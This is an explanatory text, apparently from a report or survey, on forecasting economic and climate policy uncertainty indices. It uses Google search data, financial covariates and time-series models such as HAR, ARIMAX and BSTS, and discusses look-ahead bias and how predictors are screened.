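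Searches that rise before newspaper coverage does may still follow coverage in other media. Television is Americans' main source of news, according to a survey that Bontempi and colleagues cite, so an evening broadcast may prompt searches before newspapers give a subject much space. This possibility weakens the claim that the public's interest is spontaneous, but it matters less to forecasters, who can use an early signal whatever its origin.

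Monthly data hide changes within a month, so Bontempi and colleagues also compared daily searches with articles in the *New York Times* around selected events. Searches for "interest rates" rose after the Federal Reserve's decision of 14 December 2016, even though the newspaper had been writing about rates for weeks. Searches for "FDIC", the agency that insures US bank deposits, peaked after regulators seized IndyMac Bank in July 2008 and the newspaper reported it. Searches for "unemployment benefits" continued during the 2008 and 2020 crises even when the newspaper published nothing about them.

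Searches for "Affordable Care Act" barely changed in response to articles in the summer of 2013, then climbed in September during the budget standoff that led to a government shutdown on 1 October. Bontempi and colleagues attribute the rise to uncertainty about the law. But the law's new insurance marketplaces also opened on 1 October, so many people may have been searching because they were preparing to buy insurance.

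### Uncertainty indices built from searches

Several economists have combined search terms into a single index, mostly to measure uncertainty rather than to forecast the EPU index. The number of terms varies widely from index to index.

In *Google search-based metrics, policy-related uncertainty and macroeconomic conditions*, Donadelli (2014) built three US indices, each from Google searches for a single phrase: "US stock market", "US politics" or "US Fed". Using monthly data from 2004 to 2013, he estimated that industrial production, share prices and consumer confidence fell and unemployment rose after a jump in each index, much as they did after a jump in the EPU index. Donadelli concludes that searches and the EPU index measure closely related things. The similar responses are weak evidence of this, because the sample contains only one severe recession, and any two series that rose in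 late 2008 would appear to precede the same slump.

Castelnuovo and Tran (2017), in *Google It Up!*, picked search terms connected with uncertainty from the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a regular summary of business conditions, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's policy statements. For example, they took "bank deposit", "consumer confidence", "consumer uncertainty" and "financial markets" from a July 2009 passage about uncertain consumers increasing their bank deposits. The final lists have 79 terms for the United States and 78 for Australia.

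Google Trends compares at most five terms per request, so Castelnuovo and Tran included the same benchmark term in every request and used it to put all the others on a common scale. They then added up the results, so popular terms count for more than rare ones. "Bankruptcy", "stock market" and "United States Congress" repeatedly appear among the terms behind the US index's spikes.

Bontempi and colleagues started instead from the 210 policy terms that Baker and colleagues use for their newspaper categories, and turned them into 183 queries that people might type. "Healthcare" became "healthcare reform", for example, because most people who search for health care have a medical question. They left out "COVID-19" and "pandemic" so that the index would reflect interest in economic policy during the pandemic rather than in the disease. In their 2019 version, they removed blocks of terms to test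 whether the choice of terms mattered, and the reduced indices had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with the full one.

| Index | Search terms | Same-month correlation with the EPU index | Test of timing against news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donadelli | One phrase in each of three US indices | None reported | None |
| Castelnuovo and Tran | 79 for the US, 78 for Australia | US 0.28, Australia 0.50 (2004 to 2016) | None |
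| Bontempi and colleagues | 183 for the US, 136 for Italy | US 0.09 (to November 2019), 0.18 (to May 2020) | By policy category |

These correlations are low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two series have in common, and that share is about 8% for Castelnuovo and Tran's US index and less than 1% for the EURQ index before the pandemic. The EURQ index has the lower correlation even though its terms come from the makers of the EPU index. A search index is therefore a poor substitute for a newspaper index, and forecasters cannot assume that the two measure the same thing. Searches could still provide a useful lead if, for example, they rise two months before the news.

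Growth in total searches may also distort indices with very few terms. Bontempi and colleagues built Italian versions of earlier search indices that used one, three and fifteen terms. The one-term and fifteen-term versions declined continuously from 2004, which is the pattern such growth would produce.

Other researchers have extended the approach to more countries. *The Google Trends Uncertainty (GTU) Index* (Weinberg, 2020) builds a weekly measure for Germany, France, Italy and Spain and uses it in a one-step-ahead forecast. Kupfer and Zorn cover nine Eastern European countries without needing to know the local languages, because their method relies on Google's own topics and categories (summarised in the University of Innsbruck's *New publication on the measurement of economic policy uncertainty*). Bontempi and colleagues object that nobody outside Google can check which searches these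 topics and categories contain. Later works that cite *Google It Up!* include search-based indices for Turkey (2019) and India (2023).

Donadelli and Gerotto (2019) instead chose searches on subjects that may worsen people's mood but do not refer directly to finance or economic policy. An index of these searches might capture a general anxiety that precedes economic worries, but its link to policy uncertainty is less direct, so a forecaster would need stronger evidence before relying on it.

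Castelnuovo and Tran's comparisons with other measures suggest that searches partly reflect the state of the economy. Their US search index has a correlation of 0.63 with an index of macroeconomic uncertainty and 0.54 with expected stock market volatility, about twice its correlation with the EPU index. The EPU index also has a correlation of 0.54 with stock market volatility, so it is more strongly correlated with volatility than with these searches, and stock market data are available immediately.

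### Economic and financial indicators

Economic conditions can affect policy uncertainty in several ways. In a recession, governments propose stimulus packages, bank rescues and tax changes, and opponents contest them. Climate measures may become harder to pass if voters fear for their jobs, which makes climate policy less predictable too. Indebted households are sensitive to interest rates and to anything that raises their bills, so they press politicians to provide relief or delay costly reforms. Tight credit can lead central banks and regulators to intervene, often with untested rules. Asset prices may move earliest, because investors trade on what they expect governments to do.

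The recession channel is weaker in the data than this reasoning suggests. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bontempi and colleagues compared average uncertainty during and outside US recessions from 2004 to 2014. The VIX, a measure of expected stock market volatility, was twice as high in recessions. The newspaper-based policy index was about the same in both (a ratio of 0.99). The debt ceiling dispute of 2011, for example, took place during an economic recovery. Over the longer period in the 2021 version, the ratio is above one, but the newspaper index still follows the business cycle less closely than financial measures do.

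A jump in policy uncertainty can itself depress investment and share prices, so a fall in the stock market may be an early response to a dispute that newspapers cover heavily a month later. A forecaster can use that pattern without knowing its cause. However, searches and financial indicators may then contain the same information. In the 2019 version of the EURQ study, surprises in the search index helped predict the VIX and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, while surprises in newspaper coverage did not.

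*How Google Trends can improve market predictions* (2022) found predictive links between six policy-related search terms and the Warsaw stock index from 2015 to 2019. It found such links for twelve terms from June 2016 to May 2021, a period that includes the pandemic. Share prices also predicted searches more strongly in the later period. Such search terms may add little to a model that already includes share prices.

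For US indicators, forecasters often turn to FRED-MD, a free database that Michael McCracken and Serena Ng designed and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updates every month. It contains more than 120 monthly series, most of which go back to 1959, in eight groups:

- output and income
- the labour market
- housing
- consumption, orders and inventories
- money and credit
- interest and exchange rates
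- prices
- the stock market

Each series has a recommended transformation, such as monthly growth for industrial production. The transformations matter because two series that both trend upward can look related when they have nothing else in common. The bank also keeps past vintages of the data, which forecasters need for a realistic test. The database's size is a difficulty because three monthly lags of each series give a forecaster more than 360 candidate predictors, and there are fewer months of search data than that.

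Business-cycle indicators such as employment and production describe the economy over a few years. Financial-cycle indicators describe slower swings in borrowing and property prices, which can take fifteen years or more to complete. Forecasters usually express them as ratios, because the amount of debt alone means little without the income that supports it:

credit-to-GDP ratio = 100 × (debt of households and businesses) / (annual GDP)

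house-price-to-income ratio = (average house price) / (average annual household income)

debt-service ratio = 100 × (annual interest and repayments) / (annual income)

The debt-service ratio shows how a change in interest rates reaches households. Suppose a family's debt equals one year's income and it repays in equal instalments over 18 years. For an interest rate r, the annual payment as a share of income is:

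r / [1 − (1 + r)^−18]

The family pays 7.9% of its income at 4% interest and 9.9% at 7% on the same debt. At the higher rate, it has less left for everything else and more reason to care about mortgage relief or energy taxes. The share of income that goes to debt payments rises gradually where most mortgages have fixed rates.

These ratios pose two problems in a monthly forecast. First, a search-based model that starts in 2004 covers little more than one full financial cycle, so its data provide little evidence about how policy uncertainty behaves at different stages of the cycle. Second, GDP is quarterly, and interpolating the ratios to get monthly values introduces look-ahead, the use of data from after the forecast date. If the credit-to-GDP ratio is 150 at the end of March and 156 at the end of June, a straight line between them gives 152 for April, but that figure depends on the June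 value. A forecaster can avoid this by using the last published ratio until the next one appears.

### A forecast of European policy uncertainty

Degiannakis and Filis, in *Forecasting European Economic Policy Uncertainty*, tested financial variables as predictors of the European EPU index. Their data covered 145 months, from August 2003 to August 2015. They fitted each model on a rolling window of 100 months and forecast up to twelve months ahead. This left 45 months for testing, from December 2011 to August 2015.

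Their model is a heterogeneous autoregression, or HAR, which economists originally developed for stock market volatility. It predicts the index from its value last month and its averages over the past three and twelve months. The extended version, HAR-X, adds the same three terms for one covariate, X:

log EPU(t) = w₀ + w₁ E₁ + w₂ E₃ + w₃ E₁₂ + w₄ X₁ + w₅ X₃ + w₆ X₁₂ + error(t)

Here E₁ is last month's log EPU, and E₃ and E₁₂ are its averages over the previous 3 and 12 months. X₁, X₃ and X₁₂ are the same measures for the log of the covariate. The averages let the model use twelve months of data with three coefficients instead of twelve. For example, if w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is 0.3 and w₃ is 0.24, last month gets a weight of 0.4 + 0.3/3 + 0.24/12 = 0.52. The two months before it get 0.12 each, and the nine before those get 0.02 each.

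Degiannakis and Filis tried eight covariates, one at a time. Seven were realised volatilities, which measure how much a price moved during the month: two European stock indices, the US S&P 500, the pound and the euro against the dollar, Brent crude oil, and US ten-year government debt. The eighth was the global EPU index. The table gives the mean squared error of selected models divided by that of a no-change forecast, so lower values are better. The AR(1) model uses only last month's value of the index.

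| Months ahead | AR(1) | HAR, no covariate | HAR + global EPU | HAR + Euro Stoxx 50 volatility | HAR + euro-dollar volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.158 | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.245 | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.498 |
| 6 | 0.587 | 0.279 | 0.186 | 0.234 | 0.948 |
| 9 | 0.741 | 0.468 | 0.288 | 0.307 | 2.267 |
| 12 | 0.855 | 0.715 | 0.337 | 0.419 | 5.153 |

With global EPU as the covariate, the HAR model's mean squared error was 66% to 82% lower than the no-change forecast's, depending on the horizon. At short horizons, most of that reduction did not come from global EPU. Adding global EPU to the HAR model raised its error by 10% one month ahead, but lowered it by 11% at three months, 33% at six and 53% at twelve.

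The no-change forecast is also a suspiciously weak benchmark. If the correlation between one month's value and the next is ρ, the best AR(1) forecast should have a mean squared error about (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a no-change forecast. For a persistent series, ρ is positive, so the ratio is above 0.5. A ratio of 0.186 would require a ρ of about −0.63, meaning that high months tend to be followed by low ones. The no-change forecast's mean squared error also falls from 5,144 at one month to 3,879 at twelve, although errors normally grow with the horizon. Its typical error one month ahead is 72 points, more than the European index's standard deviation of 54. Chance could explain part of this in a 45-month test, but comparisons with the plain HAR model show more reliably what the covariates add.

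Degiannakis and Filis also counted how often five of the models correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall. One month ahead, the model with global EPU was right 51.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Two or more months ahead, it was right 61% to 79% of the time. The model with S&P 500 volatility gave the best result one month ahead, at 69.7%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/33, so they appear to come from 33 forecasts, of which the global EPU model got 17 right at one month and 26 at nine months. Nine-month forecasts from neighbouring months overlap heavily, so those 26 correct forecasts are much weaker evidence than 26 independent ones.

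Global EPU's past values contain some of European EPU's own past. The global index is a weighted average of national indices, including those of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, the five countries behind the European index. Degiannakis and Filis also tested the US EPU index, which contains no European newspapers and so helps to separate European from outside influences. It reduced the plain HAR model's error by 48% at twelve months, nearly as much as global EPU did, but by only 7% at six months, compared with 33% for global EPU. The twelve-month gain therefore seems to come largely from outside Europe, while the six-month gain may come more from the European countries in the global index.

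Among the financial covariates, stock market volatility was the most useful. The volatility of the Euro Stoxx 50 made almost no difference one month ahead but reduced the plain model's error by 41% at twelve months. The index's implied volatility, which is calculated from option prices, worked better at short range, reducing the error by 15% at one month. A formal comparison usually placed stock volatility, US government debt volatility and global EPU together among the best models, so none of the three was clearly the best.

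Other covariates made the forecasts much worse. Adding euro-dollar volatility made the plain model's error seven times as large at twelve months ahead. A broad index of financial uncertainty, built by other economists from 148 indicators, raised the error slightly at one month and almost doubled it at twelve. The model had seven coefficients to fit and at most 100 months of data, so a relationship that held during the 2008 crisis could easily distort later forecasts.

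Degiannakis and Filis tried 25 covariates at twelve horizons each, so some of the 300 results would look good by luck. They also tested only one period, which began during the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. Buliskeria, Baxa and Šestořád (2024) found in *Uncertain Trends in Economic Policy Uncertainty* that trends in the German, French and UK indices depend on how researchers adjust the raw article counts. All three countries feed into the European index being forecast, so a model may partly be forecasting the effects of that adjustment.

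### Commodity prices and later studies

Degiannakis and Filis knew of only one earlier attempt to predict an EPU index, by Wang and co-authors (2015), which found that changes in commodity prices tend to precede changes in US policy uncertainty. In Degiannakis and Filis's own tests, adding Brent oil volatility to the plain HAR model made its forecasts worse at every horizon. The two findings are compatible because volatility doesn't distinguish a price rise from a fall, and the direction may matter. A jump in the oil price, for example, may lead to arguments over fuel taxes or subsidies. The studies also predicted different indices, and a commodity that matters for US policy debates may matter less in Europe.

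Later work has added little direct evidence on the EPU index. *New News is Bad News* (2023) regresses US policy uncertainty on economic conditions twelve months earlier. Faster growth in industrial production preceded lower uncertainty, as the recession channel implies, but the result fell just short of the usual 5% significance level (t = −1.88). Unemployment had no detectable effect (t = −0.02). The regression uses the same data to estimate and evaluate the relationships, so it does not show that production would have improved a real forecast. Besher and colleagues used both macro-financial variables and Google searches to forecast climate policy uncertainty.

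## How outside predictors enter a forecast equation

Forecasters usually begin with an autoregression, an equation that predicts a series from its own past. The simplest version uses one past value:

y(t+1) = c + φ y(t) + error(t+1)

Here y(t) is an uncertainty index in month t, and φ is the share of this month's value that carries over to the next. If the constant c is 30 and φ is 0.7, the index averages 30/(1 − 0.7) = 100 in the long run. After a month at 200, the equation predicts 170, then 149, with later predictions continuing to fall towards 100.

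An outside predictor enters with its own coefficient:

y(t+1) = c + φ y(t) + b x(t) + error(t+1)

Let x(t) be a search index, measured as the distance from its average. If its coefficient b is 0.5 and the index is 20 points above average, the forecast rises by 10 points. If b is 0, the equation reduces to the no-covariate benchmark.

### ARIMA with covariates

An autoregressive integrated moving average model, or ARIMA, adds two features to the autoregression. It can predict changes in the index instead of its level, which suits a series that drifts upward, and it can learn from its own recent errors. A simple version is:

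Δy(t) = φ Δy(t−1) + ε(t) + θ ε(t−1)

Δy(t) is the change since the previous month, and ε(t) is the error. Suppose the index rose by 20 last month, 10 more than the model predicted. If φ is 0.4 and θ is −0.5, the model predicts a change of 0.4 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 this month.

ARFIMA, a variant for series with long memory, takes only a fraction of a difference. If the fraction is 0.4, it subtracts 40% of last month's value from this month's, then 12% of the value from two months ago, 6.4% of the value from three months ago, and smaller and smaller shares of older values. Distant months therefore still have some influence on the forecast.

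There are two common ways to add a covariate to these models, and R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) notes that people often confuse them. An ARIMAX model puts the covariate next to the past values of the index:

y(t) = φ y(t−1) + b x(t) + ε(t)

A regression with ARIMA errors first explains the index by the covariate, then models what is left over, n(t):

y(t) = b x(t) + n(t), where n(t) = φ n(t−1) + ε(t)

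The coefficient b means different things in the two models. Suppose φ is 0.7 and searches rise by one point for a single month. In the ARIMAX model, the index rises by b that month and is still 0.7b higher one month later and 0.49b higher after two. In the regression, it rises by b and returns to its earlier level the next month. If the rise in searches is permanent, the index ends up about 3.3b higher in the ARIMAX model and b higher in the regression. The choice of model makes very little difference for forecasting, according to MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations*, but only the regression coefficient has its usual interpretation.

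A model's name does not always show which version a forecaster used. *Multivariate linear regression with ARMA errors* explains that R's standard ARIMA functions fit a regression with autocorrelated errors when a user supplies covariates. Besher and colleagues used R's *forecast* package for the model they call ARIMA-X, so it is probably a regression of this kind.

An ordinary regression would be simpler, but it treats the errors of different months as unrelated. Uncertainty indices are persistent, so a month above the regression line tends to follow another. According to the lecture slides *dynamic regression*, p-values are usually too small when errors are correlated in this way, which makes useless covariates look significant.

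### The BSTS equations

A Bayesian structural time series model, or BSTS, splits the index into separate parts. Scott and Varian (2013), both at Google, introduced it in *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series* for short-term forecasting with search data. The observation equation adds up the parts:

y(t) = μ(t) + τ(t) + β₁ x₁(t) + … + β_K x_K(t) + ε(t)

The trend is μ(t), the seasonal effect is τ(t), and each of the K covariates has a coefficient β. If the trend is 120, the usual November effect is 8 and the covariates add 15, the forecast for November is 143.

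Nobody can observe the trend or the seasonal effect directly, so three more equations describe how they evolve:

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + δ(t−1) + u(t)

δ(t) = δ(t−1) + v(t)

τ(t) = −[τ(t−1) + τ(t−2) + … + τ(t−S+1)] + w(t)

Each month, the trend changes by its current slope, δ, plus a random amount, u. The slope also changes by a random amount, v. S is the number of seasons, 12 for monthly data, and the third equation makes any 12 consecutive seasonal effects add up to zero on average. The random change w lets the seasonal pattern shift slowly over the years. After each new observation, an algorithm called the Kalman filter compares it with the prediction and adjusts the estimates of all the parts.

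The size of the random changes determines how quickly the model discounts old data. *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (Scott, 2017) explains this using a model with only a level and noise. The best forecast is the average of all past values if the level never changes, and the last value if there is no noise. Between these extremes, the weight on older months declines exponentially. For example, if the monthly changes in the level have half the variance of the noise, the last month eventually gets a weight of 1/2, the month before it 1/4, and the one before that 1/8.

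A changing slope helps the model follow a rise in uncertainty but makes distant forecasts very imprecise. Suppose the slope typically changes by one point per month. These changes alone give the trend a standard deviation of about 2 points after 3 months and about 66 points after 24, because an early change in slope affects every later month. Scott shows the same problem in a 360-day forecast of the S&P 500, where the model gave the index a small chance of falling close to zero. A version in which the slope returns to a long-run average produced a much more plausible range.

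Besher and colleagues built their models from different components for each forecast horizon. For the main US CPU index, their 12-month model has only a trend with a slope. The 24-month model adds a separate level, an autoregressive component and a seasonal component. The separate level is redundant because a trend with a slope already includes random changes in the level.

The coefficients β are normally fixed over time. A spike-and-slab prior gives each one a stated probability of being exactly zero, which keeps many covariates out of the equation. Coefficients can also vary over time, but in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, Scott and Varian (2013) recommend this for only a few of them because economic samples are usually small.

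### The problem of future covariates

In the BSTS observation equation, the index and the covariates belong to the same month, which suits a nowcast. Scott's example is the weekly number of new US claims for unemployment insurance. The official figure comes out several days after the week ends, but data on that week's searches for phrases such as "how to file for unemployment" are available before then.

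Same-month covariate values are not available for a forecast of next year. The *bsts* software needs a value of every covariate for every period it forecasts, according to R Documentation's *Prediction for Bayesian Structural Time Series*. A 24-month forecast with 60 covariates therefore requires 1,440 values, nearly all of them unknown on the forecast date. ARIMA models with same-month covariates have the same problem.

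One solution is to use only covariate values that already exist and fit a separate equation for each horizon, h:

y(t+h) = c_h + φ_h y(t) + b_h x(t) + error(t+h)

In a direct forecast with h = 12, the forecaster regresses each month's index on the index and the searches from 12 months earlier, then applies the coefficients to today's values. BSTS software does not create lagged covariates automatically, so the user has to create them. Local projections work in the same way as direct forecasts. Besher and colleagues use them to estimate how the CPU index responds to surprises in 16 economic variables over 24 months.

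Direct forecasts have fewer observations to estimate from at long horizons. The search data cover 210 months, from January 2004 to June 2021, but only the first 186 can be paired with an index value 24 months later within that period. These pairs also overlap heavily, since the period contains fewer than nine separate 24-month spans. The estimates can therefore depend on one or two episodes.

Another solution is to forecast the covariates too. In an iterated forecast, the forecaster predicts both the index and the covariate one month ahead, treats those predictions as data, and repeats the step until the horizon is reached. This needs only one set of coefficients, estimated from almost all the data, but errors compound. If the true φ is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.8, the estimated share that carries over is 14% too high after one month and about five times its true value after twelve. Every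 covariate also needs its own forecasting equation. If the one-month equations are correct, direct and iterated forecasts have the same weights in a large sample. If they are wrong, the direct forecast is usually safer because it estimates the relationship at the forecast horizon itself.

A forecaster can instead assume a scenario, such as a rise in unemployment to 6%, and calculate what would happen to the index. This may suit a central bank that is testing its plans against a recession. But the result depends on the scenario, which may be unlikely, and comparing the result with the actual index tests the scenario as much as the equation.

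Some predictors don't need to be forecast because their future values are already known. *Forecasting with regression* gives the example of a beer production forecast that uses only a time trend and the season. Scheduled elections and UN climate conferences could work the same way in a forecast of policy uncertainty, but search volumes and house prices could not.

### Why later values give a false result

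In a test on past data, the covariate values that would be missing when making a real forecast are available because the test months are over. Using them is look-ahead, because a forecast for June 2023 supposedly made in June 2021 would then use searches from June 2023, including reactions to news that nobody could have known two years earlier.

This mistake is easy to make because software accepts the later values without warning. An example in the R Documentation fits a model to 402 weeks of unemployment claims, then predicts the next 54 weeks using the searches people actually made in those weeks. This shows how the software works, but the accuracy would overstate what a forecaster could have achieved in week 402.

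Forecasters call this an ex post forecast, while an ex ante forecast uses only information available when the forecast is made. If ex post forecasts are accurate and ex ante forecasts are not, the errors come from the covariate forecasts rather than the equation. But ex post forecasts don't show how accurate a real forecast would have been.

Look-ahead can also enter through the coefficients. In their nowcasts of US consumer sentiment, Scott and Varian used only the previous month's sentiment and the current month's searches as inputs, but estimated the regression coefficients from the entire sample. The nowcast for 2008 therefore relied partly on relationships estimated from data up to 2012.

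Besher and colleagues describe their tests as free of leakage (look-ahead) and write that they built all predictors from "information available at time t". In describing the procedure, they do not specify where the covariate values for the test months came from. If t is the date of the forecast, they must have lagged or predicted the covariates. If t is the month being forecast, the tests use values from after the forecast date. Some of their covariates, such as house price growth, are lagged by one month, which is enough for a one-month forecast but not for a 24-month one. The answer affects how much weight their long-range results deserve, and readers should be able to find it in the published code.

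### Why a short-lived signal fades

Suppose the following two equations describe the index and the searches exactly, with both measured as distances from their averages:

y(t+1) = 0.7 y(t) + b x(t) + error

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + error

Today's searches affect next month's index with weight b. They affect the index two months ahead in two ways. They raise next month's index, of which 70% carries over, and half of today's unusual search interest continues into next month, when it affects the index again. The weight is 0.7b + 0.5b = 1.2b. For any horizon h, it is:

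b × (0.7^h − 0.5^h) / (0.7 − 0.5)

The second column of the table shows this weight. The other two columns change one number at a time, first the persistence of searches and then the persistence of the index.

| Months ahead | Index 0.7, searches 0.5 | Index 0.7, searches 0.95 | Index 0.95, searches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00b | 1.00b | 1.00b |
| 3 | 1.09b | 2.06b | 1.63b |
| 6 | 0.51b | 2.47b | 1.60b |
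| 12 | 0.07b | 2.11b | 1.20b |
| 24 | 0.001b | 1.17b | 0.65b |

In the original example, searches affect the forecast mainly in the first few months. At 12 months, their weight is 7% of the one-month weight. Their contribution to the variance of the forecast depends on the square of the weight, so it falls to less than 0.5% of its one-month value. At 24 months, today's searches add almost nothing to the forecast.

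A persistent covariate is the main exception. If 95% of its deviation from average remains from one month to the next, its weight rises for about half a year and is still above b after two years. Household debt relative to income is closer to this case than a burst of searches after a news event. A steady rise in public interest in climate policy could also be persistent, even if individual spikes are not.

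The index itself can also prolong the effect of a brief signal. In the last column, a burst of searches precedes a rise in uncertainty that takes years to fade. This matters for the CPU indices, which have long memory. But a large weight does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy, because unpredictable events also have lasting effects on a persistent index. In that column, shocks to the index alone make the forecast-error variance at 24 months more than nine times its one-month value, while the contribution of today's searches falls to 42% of its one-month value.

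Searches can also precede the outcome by a fixed delay. Scott and Varian point out that people may look up holidays or houses several months before they pay for them. If searches affected policy uncertainty only after 12 months, they would be most useful in a 12-month forecast. But a forecaster would need evidence of such a delay, which is harder to explain for policy uncertainty than for purchases because worried citizens would have to search a year before newspapers cover the subject.

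With look-ahead, the effect of searches does not fade as the forecast horizon grows. In a 24-month ex post forecast, the searches of month 23 enter with their full weight, b, just as in a one-month forecast. If a study finds that a short-lived search signal helps as much at two years as at one month, that is a reason to check where the future search values came from.

### Matching weekly searches to a monthly or quarterly target

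Search data can be weekly, while uncertainty indices are usually monthly and GDP is quarterly. The simplest way to match them is to average the weekly values over each month or quarter. If a week spans two months, the forecaster can split it by the number of days in each. Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors in a quarter's 13 weekly values are independent, their average has a typical error about 3.6 times smaller than that of a single week.

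Two weeks into a quarter, the forecaster has only two weekly values to average instead of 13. Their average is noisier than the full-quarter averages used to estimate the model, so the estimated coefficient will give it too much weight.

In *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, Ferrara and Simoni (2020) fit a separate equation for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter, using only the data that would be available by that week. The first euro area industrial production figure for the quarter arrives in week 9, so its coefficient is zero in the first eight equations. Unlike Google Trends, their search data show changes in volume relative to the first value, but the method works for either. A monthly target would need four or five equations.

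A forecaster may also want recent weeks to count for more than earlier ones. Giving each of 13 weeks its own weight would mean estimating 13 coefficients per search term. Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, instead makes the weights follow a smooth curve described by two or three estimated numbers. The curve can still give the latest week the most weight.

### Neural and pretrained forecasters

Neural networks replace the fixed straight-line relationship with a flexible one. For example, a network can learn that searches matter only when credit is tight. Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025) combine both approaches in *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*. They fit an ARFIMA model with covariates to monthly exchange rates for Brazil, Russia, India and China. They then give a small network recent exchange rates, the ARFIMA model's recent errors and the latest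 value of each covariate, such as oil price growth or global EPU.

The network predicts one month ahead. For longer horizons, it uses its own predictions as inputs, as in any iterated forecast. These predictions supply future exchange rates but not future oil prices or uncertainty, so a neural network does not by itself solve the problem of unknown covariates.

Flexible models also need a lot of data. A network with one hidden layer of 5 nodes, 3 past values of the index and 60 covariates has 326 weights to estimate. The main US CPU index provides 411 months of training data for a 24-month test. Besher, Panja and colleagues therefore limit their network to one hidden layer with at most 5 nodes.

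Larger neural forecasting models often produce direct forecasts, predicting all the months up to the horizon at once. Their software commonly separates covariates known only up to the forecast date, such as a search index, from those known in advance, such as an election date. If a user enters search data as known in advance during a test, the network will learn to rely on values that a real forecaster could not have.

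Pretrained time-series models learn general patterns from many other series before they are applied to the target. This could help with a monthly uncertainty index, which is too short to train a large network. Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, accepts both groups of covariates and can use them without further training. Amazon's case studies are from energy and retail, where some useful covariates, such as planned promotions, are known in advance. Good results in those fields are only weak evidence that the model would forecast policy uncertainty well, because future search values are unknown.

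Pretraining is another possible source of look-ahead. Uncertainty indices and economic data are freely available online, so the training data of a model trained in 2025 may include the months used in a 2021 to 2023 test. A fair test would use only months after the model's training data end and run the model with and without the search data.

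## Choosing predictors from many candidates

Forecasters of policy uncertainty can find far more candidate predictors than their data can support. Besher and colleagues had 60 macro-financial series and 30 search terms, but only 411 months of training data after setting aside 24 months for testing. An ordinary regression could include all 90 covariates, but its forecasts would probably be less accurate as a result.

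### The cost of adding everything

Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients that fit past data most closely. A useless predictor should have a coefficient of zero, but least squares almost never gives it exactly zero, because any series correlates slightly with the target by chance. These nonzero coefficients add noise to every forecast.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the exact size of this effect in a simple case. With k covariates and T observations, the expected squared forecast error is:

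σ² × [1 + k / (T − k − 1)]

Here σ² is the error variance that would remain if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. With k = 90 and T = 411, expected squared error rises by 90/320, or 28%, which raises the typical error (the RMSE) by about 13%. The table shows the increase in expected squared error for other cases. The 210 months are those with search data.

| Covariates | 411 months | 210 months |
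|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 2% |
| 30 | 8% | 17% |
| 60 | 17% | 40% |
| 90 | 28% | 76% |
| 200 | 95% | 2,222% |

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and never changes, that the covariates and errors follow normal distributions, and that each month is independent of the others. Monthly uncertainty data violate these assumptions. Neighbouring months resemble each other, so 411 months contain less information than 411 independent observations, and the estimation error may be larger than the formula predicts. The formula does allow the covariates to be correlated with one another, so a near-copy of a series already in the model adds as much estimation error as a completely new one.

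Useful covariates add the same estimation error, but they also reduce σ². The formula implies that adding k covariates improves the forecast only if they truly explain more than k/(T − 1) of the target's remaining variance. For 90 covariates, that threshold is 22% with 411 months of data and 43% with 210.

Useless predictors improve a regression's fit to past data but make its forecasts worse. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) compares a regression's error on its training data with its error on new data. Even if the new observations had the same predictor values as the old ones, the expected error would be higher by 2σ²k/T, where σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of predictors and T is the number of observations. New predictor values raise it further. With 90 useless predictors and 411 months of data, the training error averages 78% of σ², while the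 forecast error averages 128%.

### Screening one series at a time

Screening discards candidates before the forecaster fits the main model. Ferrara and Simoni had 296 search series for each of six euro area countries, or 1,776 in total, but fewer than 60 quarters of data. They needed screening because least squares has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than observations.

In one approach, researchers test each search series separately. They regress GDP growth on the official data (an opinion survey and industrial production) plus one search series, then calculate the t-statistic of the search coefficient, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. They keep the series if the absolute value of the t-statistic exceeds a threshold. For example, a coefficient of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.12 has a t-statistic of 2.5, which passes a threshold of 2.33 but not one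 of 2.58.

Including the official data makes the test more demanding. Searches about unemployment may follow GDP closely, but their coefficient will be close to zero if they only repeat what industrial production shows.

Ferrara and Simoni tried six thresholds, from 0.84 to 2.58, and labeled them by the percentage of false positives a forecaster will tolerate, from 20% down to 0.5%. But the rule accepts both large positive and large negative values, so a useless series passes at about twice the labeled rate. If all 1,776 series were useless, roughly 178 would pass at the 5% setting and 18 at the 0.5% setting.

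A theorem supports the rule by showing that, as the sample grows, the probability of selecting every relevant search series (those with non-zero coefficients) approaches one. Statisticians call this property "sure screening". The theorem requires a linear relationship, independent observations and a limited number of relevant series. Each relevant series must also be visibly related to GDP when tested without the other search series. A series whose effect shows only in combination with another may not meet this last condition.

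The guarantee does not limit how many useless series remain, so a rule that kept all 1,776 would also satisfy it. Ferrara and Simoni therefore apply shrinkage after screening. In their nowcasts, screening helped outside recessions but not during the 2008–09 recession.

### Passing two of four tests

Besher and colleagues screened 137 macro-financial series against the main US CPU index. Their basic rule was to keep a series if its link to the index was significant in at least two of four tests.

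- Transfer entropy measures how much a series' past reduces uncertainty about the index's next value, beyond what the index's own past reveals. It can detect relationships that are not straight lines.
- Granger causality, which Bontempi and colleagues applied to searches and news, asks the same question but only through a linear equation.
- Cross-correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two series after shifting one of them forward or back by some number of months. It does not account for the index's own past.
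- Wavelet coherence separates both series into short and long cycles, then measures how closely they move together at each cycle length and date.

Nearly 80 series passed at least two tests. When several measured much the same thing, Besher and colleagues kept the one that passed the most tests. For example, they kept hourly earnings in construction, which passed three tests, and dropped hourly earnings in all goods-producing industries, which passed two.

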